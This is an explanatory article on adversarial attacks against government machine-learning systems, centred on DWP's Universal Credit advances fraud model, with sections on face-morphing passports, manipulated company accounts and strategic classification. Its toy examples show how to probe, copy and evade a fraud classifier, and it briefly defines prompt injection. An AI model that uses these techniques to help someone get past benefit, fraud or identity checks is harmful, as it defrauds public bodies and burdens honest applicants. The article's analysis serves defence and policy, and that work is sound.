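# Adversarial manipulation of machine-learning decision systems in government, and how fast exploits are found

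## What do governments decide with machine learning, and who would want to manipulate it?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to past cases instead of writing rules by hand. Public bodies use it to flag suspicious benefit claims, choose whom to audit, check identities, sort applications and summarise case files. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately shaping the inputs to such a system, or the data it learns from, so that it gives the answer the manipulator wants.

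People have a clear motive to manipulate government decisions about who receives money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025–26 and estimates that it lost £6.8 billion to fraud, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The department relies on claimants to report their own circumstances accurately and on time, so much of the evidence for a decision comes from people with a stake in it. The £6.8 billion doesn't measure how often anyone fooled a model, because a claimant who hides earnings deceives the department whether or not it uses a model to check the claim.

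### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Many of these systems are classifiers, which assign each case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Their inputs are features, which are facts about the case expressed as numbers, such as hours worked, rent, or days since the last change of address. The training data consists of past cases, each labeled with its known outcome, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Training adjusts the weight on each feature until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

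Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature x by its weight w and adds the results to a constant b, giving z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If s reaches the threshold, the system flags the case.

Suppose 10,000 people ask for a payment and 200 of them are fraudsters. With a threshold of 0.8, the model flags 300 requests, of which 120 are fraudulent. The 180 honest people it flags are false positives, and the 80 fraudsters it misses are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might flag 900 requests and catch 160 fraudsters, which would reduce false negatives to 40 but raise false positives to 740. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. A manipulator usually wants to become a false negative, although somebody bidding for a public contract might also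 want to make a competitor a false positive.

### One claim, from intake to retraining

The model is one part of a decision pipeline, which includes everything between a submission and an official outcome. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in Britain's public register of algorithmic tools, describes a real pipeline, though the description has large gaps. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance on it. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Before DWP pays an advance, its model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent.

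Outsiders supply input at intake, when claimants answer the questions on the claim. The Universal Credit service passes the claim data directly to the model in real time. A system that reads letters or medical reports also needs a text extraction stage, in which software turns pages into text, and the outsider controls everything on those pages.

The model then produces its probability, and staff review the requests that score above the threshold, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains. The reviewing official looks at all the available information but does not see the score or know that a model made the referral. DWP mixes in control cases to guard against bias. The official also reads the claimant's own statements, so the claimant has input again at this stage. A refused claimant has input once more on appeal, by arguing the case and bringing new evidence.

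DWP says this arrangement involves no automated decision-making and always includes a human decision. That is true of refusals, but the same record mentions requests "approved automatically", and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, gives a median delay of zero days for requests that no fraud control picked out. Human review therefore protects an honest person from being wrongly refused by a machine, but a fraudster who gets a low score and triggers none of the department's other controls will normally be approved without an official reviewing the request.

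The exception is a random check. DWP sends officials a sample of low-risk requests to look for false negatives, combines it with a sample of high-risk ones, and compares the fraud rate in this mixture with the rate among the requests the model flagged. The flagged requests were fraudulent 2.9 times as often. (DWP writes that it combines the two samples "in equal proportions", which cannot mean half and half, since the ratio could then never exceed two. Presumably it samples both groups at the same rate or reweights them afterwards.)

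When the agency notifies an outsider of its decision, the outsider learns what worked. DWP trains the model on the results of past requests and retrains it when performance drops or a fairness check finds disparities. Current claimants therefore supply some of the data for future training, and a fraud that nobody catches may be included as a legitimate case.

It is hard to judge from outside how much the model achieves. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote to Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. He also wrote that DWP has no formal random programme to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch's account of its own investigation,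 reports that the model scored around a million people in a single year.

The model's false positives fall unevenly across groups. In 2024–25 it referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were right 0.58 times as often. It referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, with referrals about equally likely to be right. IMA (2026), a report by the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, records DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, so other features presumably account for the difference. DWP's explanation is that fraudsters misstate their circumstances, and that a fake request may look like honest requests from a particular group. If that is right, manipulation harms not just taxpayers but also the honest people whom fraudsters imitate, because they face extra checks.

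### What the official registers count

By October 2025, DWP had deployed only one machine-learning model against fraud and error, the advances model, and had four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Governments as a whole use far more models, and several now publish lists.

The longest list is the US inventory, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects each year from civilian agencies. The 2025 edition, complete in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Of these, 445 are "high-impact", and 215 of those are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Estimates of growth since 2024 differ because sources use different totals for that year. Government Executive starts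 from 1,757 and reports 105% growth, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100. Part of the growth comes from changes in how agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, its spokeswoman attributes the increase to new reporting requirements.

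Many entries are not yet in full use. Brookings finds that nearly 60% of those whose stage is known are in a pilot or earlier. The number of entries can also understate how much AI the government uses, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, and the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The bulk category matters here because it includes ordinary chatbots, and any employee using one might paste in a document that an outsider wrote. FedScoop reports that an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

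Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to the minister responsible (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). It held 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, 2025, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*) and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Most of that growth reflects a duty to publish records, so it is poor evidence of how fast the tools are spreading.

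Brazil offers the best view of how courts use AI. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, found 157 AI projects in 43 courts, 92 of them in regular use (*Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, 2025). CNJ also runs Sinapses, which a draft resolution (CNJ, 2024) defines as a platform for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing models. Only 51 of the 157 projects were registered on it, and courts did not intend to register another 21. Committee minutes from the following month (CNJ, 2025) record 55 registered projects and a complaint about low engagement. Sinapses therefore omits about two thirds of the projects CNJ found.

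### Systems that decide, rank or draft

A manipulator cares most about how directly the software's output determines the official outcome. Some software acts alone. Veterans Affairs lists among its high-impact uses a detector of anomalous behaviour with "automated enforcement", and the automatic payment of low-scoring advances works in much the same way.

Other software ranks cases for human attention. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that scans claimants' messages to their case managers and predicts from the words whether a message may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer it sooner. Nineteen of the Brazilian projects triage and distribute cases. A ranking model doesn't refuse anyone, but it determines who gets examined, and that may be the only outcome a tax evader or an unsafe restaurant would want to manipulate.

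Courts use language models to summarise documents and draft text. In the Brazilian survey, where a court could name up to five tasks for each project, 69 projects summarise documents and 56 generate text such as draft orders and judgments. The judge still signs the decision, but a judge who works from a summary relies on a program for some of the reading, and parties with opposed interests wrote many of the documents it processes. Records of who used which tools are incomplete. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), a survey of 51 courts, found that 31% automatically log the use of generative AI in judicial decisions.

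Official risk labels do not necessarily reflect the risk of manipulation. Brazilian courts rate 108 of their 157 projects as low risk. In the US, a government use of AI is high-impact only if the output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies concluded that 110 uses they had presumed high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the US test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. She seems clearly right where manipulation is concerned, because an attacker can sometimes change a decision by slightly altering a ranking or summary that is not its principal basis.

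### Who attacks, and what they can see

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Applicants want one good outcome for themselves. They know their own circumstances, the application form and whatever friends or online forums have worked out. They have some free evenings to spend on the application and perhaps enough money for an adviser's fee.

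A regulated firm deals with the same agency year after year. It can hire specialists, compare results across its branches and adjust what it reports, often without breaking any law. It wants fewer inspections, a better rating and a tax return that is accepted without questions.

Organised fraud groups want to make many claims. Using stolen or invented identities, a group can submit many versions of a claim, keep the ones that get paid, and learn from the refusals while losing little. The National Audit Office lists both organised crime and individual fraud as threats to benefits. Before DWP tightened its controls, it received around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims in 18 months, which may or may not have come from organised groups.

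Contractors and insiders may already have the code, training data or threshold that the others would pay for. They might sell this information, use it to help a friend, or hide the faults of a product they supplied. Brookings finds that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed American uses with a known origin.

A foreign state, which has the largest budget of these attackers, is the least likely to be interested in a single payment. It might want to get a person past a visa or vetting check, extract information about citizens from a model, or make a service so unreliable that people stop trusting it. States are the most speculative of the attackers, at least for benefits, where the auditor names individuals and organised criminals but not states.

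Attackers also differ in access. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outcomes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, describes a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the features and holds data resembling the training data. It calls black-box attacks the most practical and explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. An insider can come close to that worst case. A benefit claimant learns only whether the money came, which is less than the usual black-box attacker in a laboratory, who gets a label or a confidence value for every query. A fraud group that keeps records of hundreds of attempts is somewhere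 between the insider and the claimant.

Four kinds of attack from the NIST taxonomy matter most for public bodies:

- An evasion attack changes an input to a finished model so that the model gives the wrong answer.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it later errs in the attacker's favour.
- Model extraction builds a working copy of a model from observed inputs and outcomes.
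- Prompt injection places text in material that a language model reads, in the hope that the model will obey it as an instruction.

Attackers use evasion and prompt injection at intake. They extract a model by studying notices of its decisions, and poisoned data affects the model once it is retrained.

### Manipulation without a break-in

None of these attacks requires breaking into a computer. Someone who manipulates a model can use the access that every member of the public has, such as submitting a form through the proper channel. The server runs as its programmers intended, and the logs may contain nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that depend on unauthorized access, such as stealing a password or exploiting a bug in a server, to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The two kinds of attack can be combined. For example, someone who steals the model's files can then plan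 a white-box attack instead of a black-box one.

A programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting a line of code, but a classifier's weakness lies in what it learned. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are supported only by experience, so a new attack may defeat them.

Private companies face the same problems, but a shop that distrusts a customer can usually turn the customer away with little explanation, while a benefits agency has to serve everyone who is entitled. DWP once required all Universal Credit claimants to attend an interview before it paid an advance, but it now considers demanding full evidence from everybody inefficient and a burden on honest people. A claimant who is refused can appeal and can also ask again. Those rights exist for good reasons, but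 they also give an attacker more attempts and more feedback.

Public bodies must also give reasons for their decisions, which conflicts with keeping the model secret. In its register entry, DWP discloses that the advances model is a binary classifier trained on past outcomes, but withholds its architecture, training data and name under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law enforcement exemption. When staff at the IMA, a watchdog, asked whether nationality was a risk factor, DWP showed them classified material, and the IMA could tell the public only that it had been reassured.

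## How can a small change to a submission flip an automated decision?

A classifier's decision changes when the score crosses the threshold, so a small change to the input can flip the decision in a case near the threshold. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often slightly, to change the decision. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, includes one made from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original photograph a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn's program changed the pixels by amounts that a person would struggle to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

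### Following the gradient

Let x be the list of numbers that a model receives and f(x) the category it assigns. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. "Size" can mean the largest change to any one input, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, or the number of inputs that changed. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, uses a slightly different definition, in which the new answer must differ from the correct label instead of from the model's old answer. The two definitions agree whenever the model's old answer was correct, as when it flags a real fraudster.

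Trying every possible change would take far too long, so an attacker who can see inside the model uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each input increases. The score rises fastest in the direction of the gradient and falls fastest in the opposite direction. For a linear score, meaning a weighted sum like the one inside logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every case. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so the attacker takes a small step, trims any change that exceeds the budget, recalculates the gradient and steps again. Lohn used this procedure, called projected gradient descent, in the Healy Hall example.

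Small changes to each input can shift a model's score much further when the model has many inputs. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 pixels a weight of 0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Changing one pixel shifts the score by only 0.001, which is negligible. Changing all of them shifts it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0, which could easily push a case across a decision threshold. If some weights are negative, the attacker lowers those pixels, and the total shift is the same. With only ten inputs of the same weight, the score would shift by at most 0.01.

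A benefit form has far fewer inputs than a photograph, so the combined effect of many invisible changes matters less. But each field on a form tends to affect the decision more, and changing one can be enough to flip it.

### A toy claim model

Take an invented model that scores benefit claims:

s = 1.2a + 0.5n + 0.4m − 2

The variable a is 1 if the claimant's bank account changed recently and 0 otherwise, n is the number of other claims from the same address, and m is the amount requested in thousands of pounds. The system flags a claim if its score, s, is above 0. A claim for £1,500 with a recently changed account and two other claims at the address scores 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.8, so the system flags it.

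The straight-line distance from this claim to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.8 / √(1.2² + 0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.59. The nearest point on the boundary has a = 0.48, n = 1.78 and m = 1.33. No real claim can have these values, because a bank account either changed recently or it didn't, and an address can't have 1.78 other claims. An attacker would therefore look for the feasible change that is easiest to make.

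| Change to the claim | New score | Flagged? | What the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 1 to 0 | −0.4 | No | Time, or the use of a new account |
| n from 2 to 1 | 0.3 | Yes | One of the other claims |
| n from 2 to 0 | −0.2 | No | Both other claims, or this address |
| m from 1.5 to 0 | 0.2 | Yes | The entire payment |
| n from 2 to 1 and m from 1.5 to 0.75 | 0 | No | One other claim and half the money |

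Which change is easiest depends on who submits the claim. A claimant with an old bank account can easily use it. A fraud group using a stolen identity needs the money to arrive in an account it controls, so it may find it easier to give a new address than to keep the bank account unchanged.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) bases its threat models for tabular data (records made up of named fields) on the attacker's costs and gains instead of a limit on visible change. A false claim can look different from an earlier draft and still be worth submitting if the attacker expects to gain more from it than it costs.

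### Why forms differ from photographs

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe several restrictions on changing the fields in a submission that don't apply to pixels in an image. An attacker can't change a date of birth that the agency already holds. Age has to be a plausible whole number, and a total has to equal the sum of its parts. Even a permitted change can alter the facts that the decision is about. Switching "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one field, but if the applicant really has lost their job, the lender has not made a mistake by refusing the loan.

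Studies have covered these restrictions unevenly. All 53 in the review measure whether the attack succeeds, and 44 consider whether the altered records are valid. Only 11 consider whether a record would look plausible to a person, and only six consider whether it keeps its meaning. A published success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack would work on a claim that an official will read.

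How a study handles the restrictions on what counts as a valid record can greatly change its result. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts which borrowers on the Lending Club platform will default. They first used an ordinary gradient attack and then discarded the impossible records. On average, only 3.7 loans had both changed category and remained valid. One major obstacle was that the monthly instalment is calculated from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attack that changes each number separately breaks the formula.

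Zeng and colleagues then recalculated the instalment after every step, as a competent forger would, and the count rose to 2,071. When they also froze the fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, it rose to 2,832.3. Their figures imply about 2,830 changed predictions in both versions, so the attack worked just as often when it could change only the fields that borrowers influence, such as income and loan purpose. The count rose because freezing the other fields stopped the attack from producing invalid loans.

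The result was the opposite on a set of online card payments. Repairing invalid categories during the attack raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and freezing the fields outside the payer's control cut it to 4.3. Most of the useful signal was in data the attacker couldn't change. An agency could check how much of its own model's score depends on what the applicant reports and how much on records held elsewhere. For the Lending Club data, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) treats 19 of 47 inputs as unchangeable because the lender controls them, which leaves 28 open to change.

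These counts describe a model on its own. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that standard attacks don't fully capture the verification and incentives that shape real borrower fraud. A borrower can report a higher income, but a lender who asks for payslips may still refuse the loan.

### Probing a model from outside

Most attackers can't see a model's gradient, but if the system returns its score, they can estimate the gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If the system returns only a decision, they can still search for the point where the decision changes.

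Suppose a group has a recently changed account and one other claim at its address, and wants to know how much it can request under the toy model. The limit is £750, since 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 − 2 = 0. The group doesn't know the formula, but it can estimate the limit by testing the middle of a range, discarding the half that the result rules out, and repeating. Five claims narrow a range of £0 to £1,500 to less than £50. Decision-based attacks use a similar search across many inputs at once. They move from a submission that passes towards the one the attacker wants, stop where the decision flips, and test small variations there to estimate the boundary's direction.

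Probing also works on models without a usable gradient, including the decision-tree models common in fraud detection. Zeng and colleagues tested one on the card payments with a black-box method called Square Attack. The model's score for ranking fraud above honest payments fell to 0.037, when random ranking would score about 0.035. However, only about 3% of the altered payments were valid records, so a real payer could do less than the test suggests.

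In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out that a query which a security system flags can get an account suspended, while one that passes has little consequence for the attacker. They designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of these need many more queries in total. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), such stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders, so stealthy attacks may still fail.

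The number of queries an attack needs is probably not the main protection for a benefits system. Attacks on photographs can take millions of queries, and that many test claims would outnumber all the advances DWP pays in a year. But a form with a few dozen fields has a much smaller space to search than a photograph, and the toy search needed five claims.

Requiring a name on each claim protects the agency more. A real claimant has one identity, may get only one attempt, and can be prosecuted for lying. A fraud group needs a new identity and somewhere to receive the money for each claim, and it may wait days for a result. Even then, the result doesn't reliably show whether the model flagged the claim, because an official may approve a flagged claim and an unflagged one may fail another check. A refusal letter that gives reasons removes some of this doubt. The group can also reduce it by submitting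 more claims, but repeated claims leave a pattern for investigators, and the agency may retrain the model before the group finds a change that works.

### Substitutes and copies

An attacker can avoid most of these problems by practising on a different model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input designed to fool one model also fools another trained on similar data. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it in private as often as necessary, and submits only the finished result. Of the examples that fool the substitute, the share that also fool the target is called the transfer rate.

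*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) found that an attacker doesn't need the target model's design or training data if the attacker's substitute model learns from data with the same distribution. But the attacker did need to know how the fields relate to one another. Only 15 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed test whether attacks transfer from one model to another, so there is less evidence for transfer on tabular data than its reputation suggests.

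The hard part of attacking a benefits model would be obtaining data on past claims and their outcomes, which few people other than insiders and contractors could get. A regulated firm could legally use its own inspection results, though these would be a smaller sample.

Model extraction builds the substitute from the target's outputs, and Lohn notes that the copy makes other attacks easier to plan. If the toy model's scores were visible, four claims would be enough to copy it. The first, with every field at zero, would score −2. The other three would each raise a different field by one, and the changes in score would give the weights 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

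An attacker who sees only decisions learns less, but still enough to make a rough working copy of the model. With one other claim at the address, the toy model's limit is £750 after a recent change of account and £3,750 otherwise, so the change has the same effect as requesting £3,000 more. With an unchanged account and two other claims, the limit is £2,500, so each additional claim has the same effect as requesting £1,250 more. Finding each of these three limits to within £50, in a range of £0 to £5,000, takes about seven claims, or about 21 in total. The attacker can't tell whether the true weights are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4 or double those numbers (with the constant doubled too), but doesn't need to, because both versions make identical decisions.

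Real models have more fields, curved boundaries and noisier answers, all of which increase the number of claims needed to copy one. A single claimant could not submit enough. An organised group might, given how many fraudulent advance claims DWP has received in the past, although nothing suggests that anyone used those claims to copy a model.

### Company accounts that fool a fraud score

In financial reporting, the filer supplies almost every input. Listed American companies send an annual report, the 10-K, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a struggling firm could alter its 10-K to look both more profitable and less fraudulent.

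The paper measures profit by earnings per share, which is net income minus preferred dividends, divided by the number of common shares. It measures fraud by the M-score, a widely used linear formula that combines eight accounting ratios. A score above −1.78 suggests that a company is probably manipulating its earnings, while −2.50 suggests that it probably isn't. The formula's weights are public, so this is a white-box attack that any firm could attempt.

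The data covered 402 companies with confirmed fraud and 979 years of filings. Accountants and a lawyer helped to define the manipulations, all of which are illegal and familiar from real cases. An invented sale raises both revenue and the money that customers appear to owe. Other manipulations shift expenses between categories or relabel short-term debt as long-term. Changing linked accounts together keeps the books balanced, which is the accounting equivalent of recalculating the loan instalment. Raff and colleagues capped the relative change to any basic entry at 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, and note that a real fraud has involved changes of more than 70%.

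Ordinary gradient attacks mostly failed because the two goals conflict. Raising earnings also raised the fraud score, and lowering the fraud score also reduced earnings. The best standard method achieved both goals in 13% of years. Raff and colleagues' method checks at each step which goal is doing worse and concentrates on that one. It achieved both in 49% of years with the 5% cap, 61% with 10%, 66% with 20% and 64% with 40%.

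The abstract reports earnings inflated by 100–200% in about half of cases, but the average increases in the results are 33% to 58%, depending on the cap, with fraud scores 9% to 16% lower. These percentages are the change divided by the average of the old and new values. On that scale, a 58% increase means earnings about 80% higher. The maximum is 200%, which a firm reaches whenever it turns a loss into a profit. The abstract's larger figures seem to describe a subgroup of firms whose earnings were especially easy to inflate.

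A more serious limitation of the success rates is that they count every year in which earnings rose and the fraud score fell, by any amount. A company could meet both conditions and still score above −1.78, so a regulator using that threshold would still flag it. The study shows that firms can often lower the score, but not that they can flip half of all decisions.

Raff and colleagues also checked the altered reports against a second fraud formula, the S-score, which the attack had not targeted. With the different caps, 27% to 37% of years met all three goals. This looks like chance, although they regard it as encouraging for the attacker. The S-score fell in 53% to 56% of years, barely more than half, and multiplying those rates by the success rates on the original two goals gives almost exactly the three-way results. When the attack targeted all three measures, as a firm that knew about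 the second formula could do, it met all three goals in 43% to 63% of years.

Raff and colleagues consider a ceiling of 66% fairly reassuring, since attacks on image classifiers often do far better. They attribute it largely to the small number of ratios, citing theoretical work showing that the risk to a linear model depends mainly on how many inputs it has. This is consistent with the 1,000-pixel calculation. They also stress that their method does nothing to evade an audit, and that journalists and investors also uncover fraud.

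### One photograph, two people

An attacker who targets an identity check again has the advantages of working with an image, which has thousands of adjustable pixels and no totals that must balance. A face morph blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance from NIST, explains that if a morph gets onto a passport, either person can travel on it. The passport is genuine, so checking its security features does not reveal the morph.

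Face recognition software computes how similar two photographs are and accepts them as the same person if the similarity passes a threshold. A morph, which blends photographs of two people, is similar enough to each of them to pass for both. Someone can make one with a phone app or desktop program, without using a gradient or knowing anything about the software at the border. Morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and of similar age and race, because the photograph also has to convince a border guard.

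Face morphing exploits application processes that accept the applicant's own photograph. In slides from about 2024, NIST shows how an accomplice could post a printed morph (a blend of faces) to a passport office, which scans it and issues a passport that somebody else can use. The slides describe the US process as susceptible and report that every modern face recognition algorithm NIST had tested was vulnerable. They also cite a German activist who obtained a passport in 2018 with a photograph that blended in the face of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

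Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* (2022) reports a Slovenian official's account of several passengers on one flight in 2020 who had passed through automated gates with morphed passports. They had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada. A Polish border guard caught one of them. NIST's slides cite more than 40 detected cases in Slovenia from 2020 onwards and more than 1,000 reported across the EU. Ngan and Grother say the true prevalence is unknown, and that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work.

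According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed at a 2026 workshop that leading developers' algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years earlier, but their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all. The two are presumably connected, since software that recognises a traveller after ten years of ageing has to tolerate some difference between faces.

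Agencies can instead run a separate morph detector, which comes in two types. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a live picture taken at the border.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to raise a false alarm on one genuine photograph in 100. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best detectors could catch up to 100% at the same false-alarm rate if they had trained on examples from the software that made the morph. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall to well below 40%. An attacker may therefore defeat a detector by choosing a newer app. Printing and scanning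 the photograph can also hide traces of the morphing.

Differential detectors perform more consistently. In NIST's 2025 figures, the best of them detected 72% to 90% of morphs, depending on the morphing software. In her 2026 talk, Ngan gave a rate of roughly 72% for a leading differential detector, again with one false alarm in 100. These detectors can also miss particular types of morph. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) describes one that caught all 40 morphs of each of two types but missed 23 of 40 made with an older technique that aligns facial landmarks. The exact rates are imprecise with so few images, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

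When morphs are rare, even a good detector can flag far more honest applicants than dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for passports and ten of them submit morphs. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag about seven morphs and about 100 honest applicants, so roughly 14 of every 15 investigations would concern an innocent person. That may be why Ngan suggests running detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's ongoing evaluation, now ranks detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms in 1,000, which would reduce the number of honest applicants flagged in this example to about 30 but let more morphs through.

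The more reliable remedy is to stop applicants from supplying their own photos. According to NIST's slides, Norway and Sweden already take passport photos live, with Germany due to follow in 2025. The slides also note that this would work only if every country did it, and that some morphed passports are already in circulation.

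## When does adapting to a known rule become manipulation, and does secrecy help?

Submitting a morphed passport photograph is fraud, but people also adjust to official rules in harmless or even welcome ways. For example, someone who learns that a parole model counts past employment and gang membership might find a job and leave the gang. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* uses a similar example of honest improvement, in which a person's score improves because they have become less likely to reoffend.

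Patent applicants can game the system lawfully. They have long adjusted their applications to steer them towards units of the US patent office that grant more patents, according to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report for a federal body that studies administrative procedure. The invention is no better than before, but the applicant hasn't lied about it, whereas a taxpayer who reports a false income has deceived the government.

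*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as a deliberate change that affects a model's estimate but not the characteristic the model is meant to estimate. If a health insurer's model rewards buying carrots, a customer who eats them is improving, while one who leaves them in the fridge is gaming the model. The definition covers both the patent applicant and the lying taxpayer, and is not meant as a moral judgement.

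Gaming can lead to a better decision when the model measures the wrong thing. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a parole board that cares only about violent crime but uses a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. A non-violent prisoner hides a drug addiction, gets a better score and is paroled, as the board would have wanted. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and argues that gaming can be a legitimate form of resistance in welfare, health and insurance. An agency can hardly let applicants lie whenever they think its model is wrong, but if many people who deserve a better outcome are gaming the model, it may need fixing.

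### The agency moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat gaming as a game between two players. The agency publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. An applicant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The applicant's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Turning a refusal into an acceptance raises f by 2, so a refused applicant changes something only if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than 2. The agency knows this and chooses f to maximise

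Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))],

where h(x) is the correct decision for the applicant's original features. It wants to be right about who people were before they started adjusting.

Suppose an agency offers a £200 training grant, and the people who will finish the course are exactly those who score 60 or more. Forty people apply, one at each score from 41 to 80, so 21 of them deserve the grant. Anyone can raise their score by paying £20 per point for certificates that teach nothing.

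If the agency publishes a threshold of 60, an applicant with 51 points spends £180 to gain £200. An applicant with 50 would have to spend the full £200 and doesn't bother. Nine undeserving people therefore get the grant. The agency can respond by raising the threshold:

| Threshold | Undeserving people paid | Deserving people who must buy points | What those deserving people spend |
|---|---|---|---|
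| 60 | 9 | 0 | £0 |
| 64 | 5 | 4 | £200 |
| 69 | 0 | 9 | £900 |

With the threshold at 69, the agency makes no mistakes and saves £1,800 in wrong payments. But deserving applicants with scores from 60 to 68 now have to spend £900 between them on worthless certificates, the same amount that undeserving applicants spent when the threshold was 60.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average minimum amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to be accepted. In the example, it rises from zero to about £43. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in accuracy over the ordinary threshold increases the burden. They suggest a threshold between the two extremes, such as 64 here, chosen according to how much harm each kind of error does.

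The threshold of 69 also works perfectly only because everyone pays the same price for points and is willing to buy them. A deserving applicant with 65 points who objects to buying more, or doesn't know it's possible, loses the grant. If points cost some applicants £40 each, perhaps because they live far from a test centre, they will buy at most four, and those who score from 60 to 64 will miss out on a grant they deserve. The right threshold for this group would be 64, so no single threshold is right for everyone. Milli and colleagues find more generally that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

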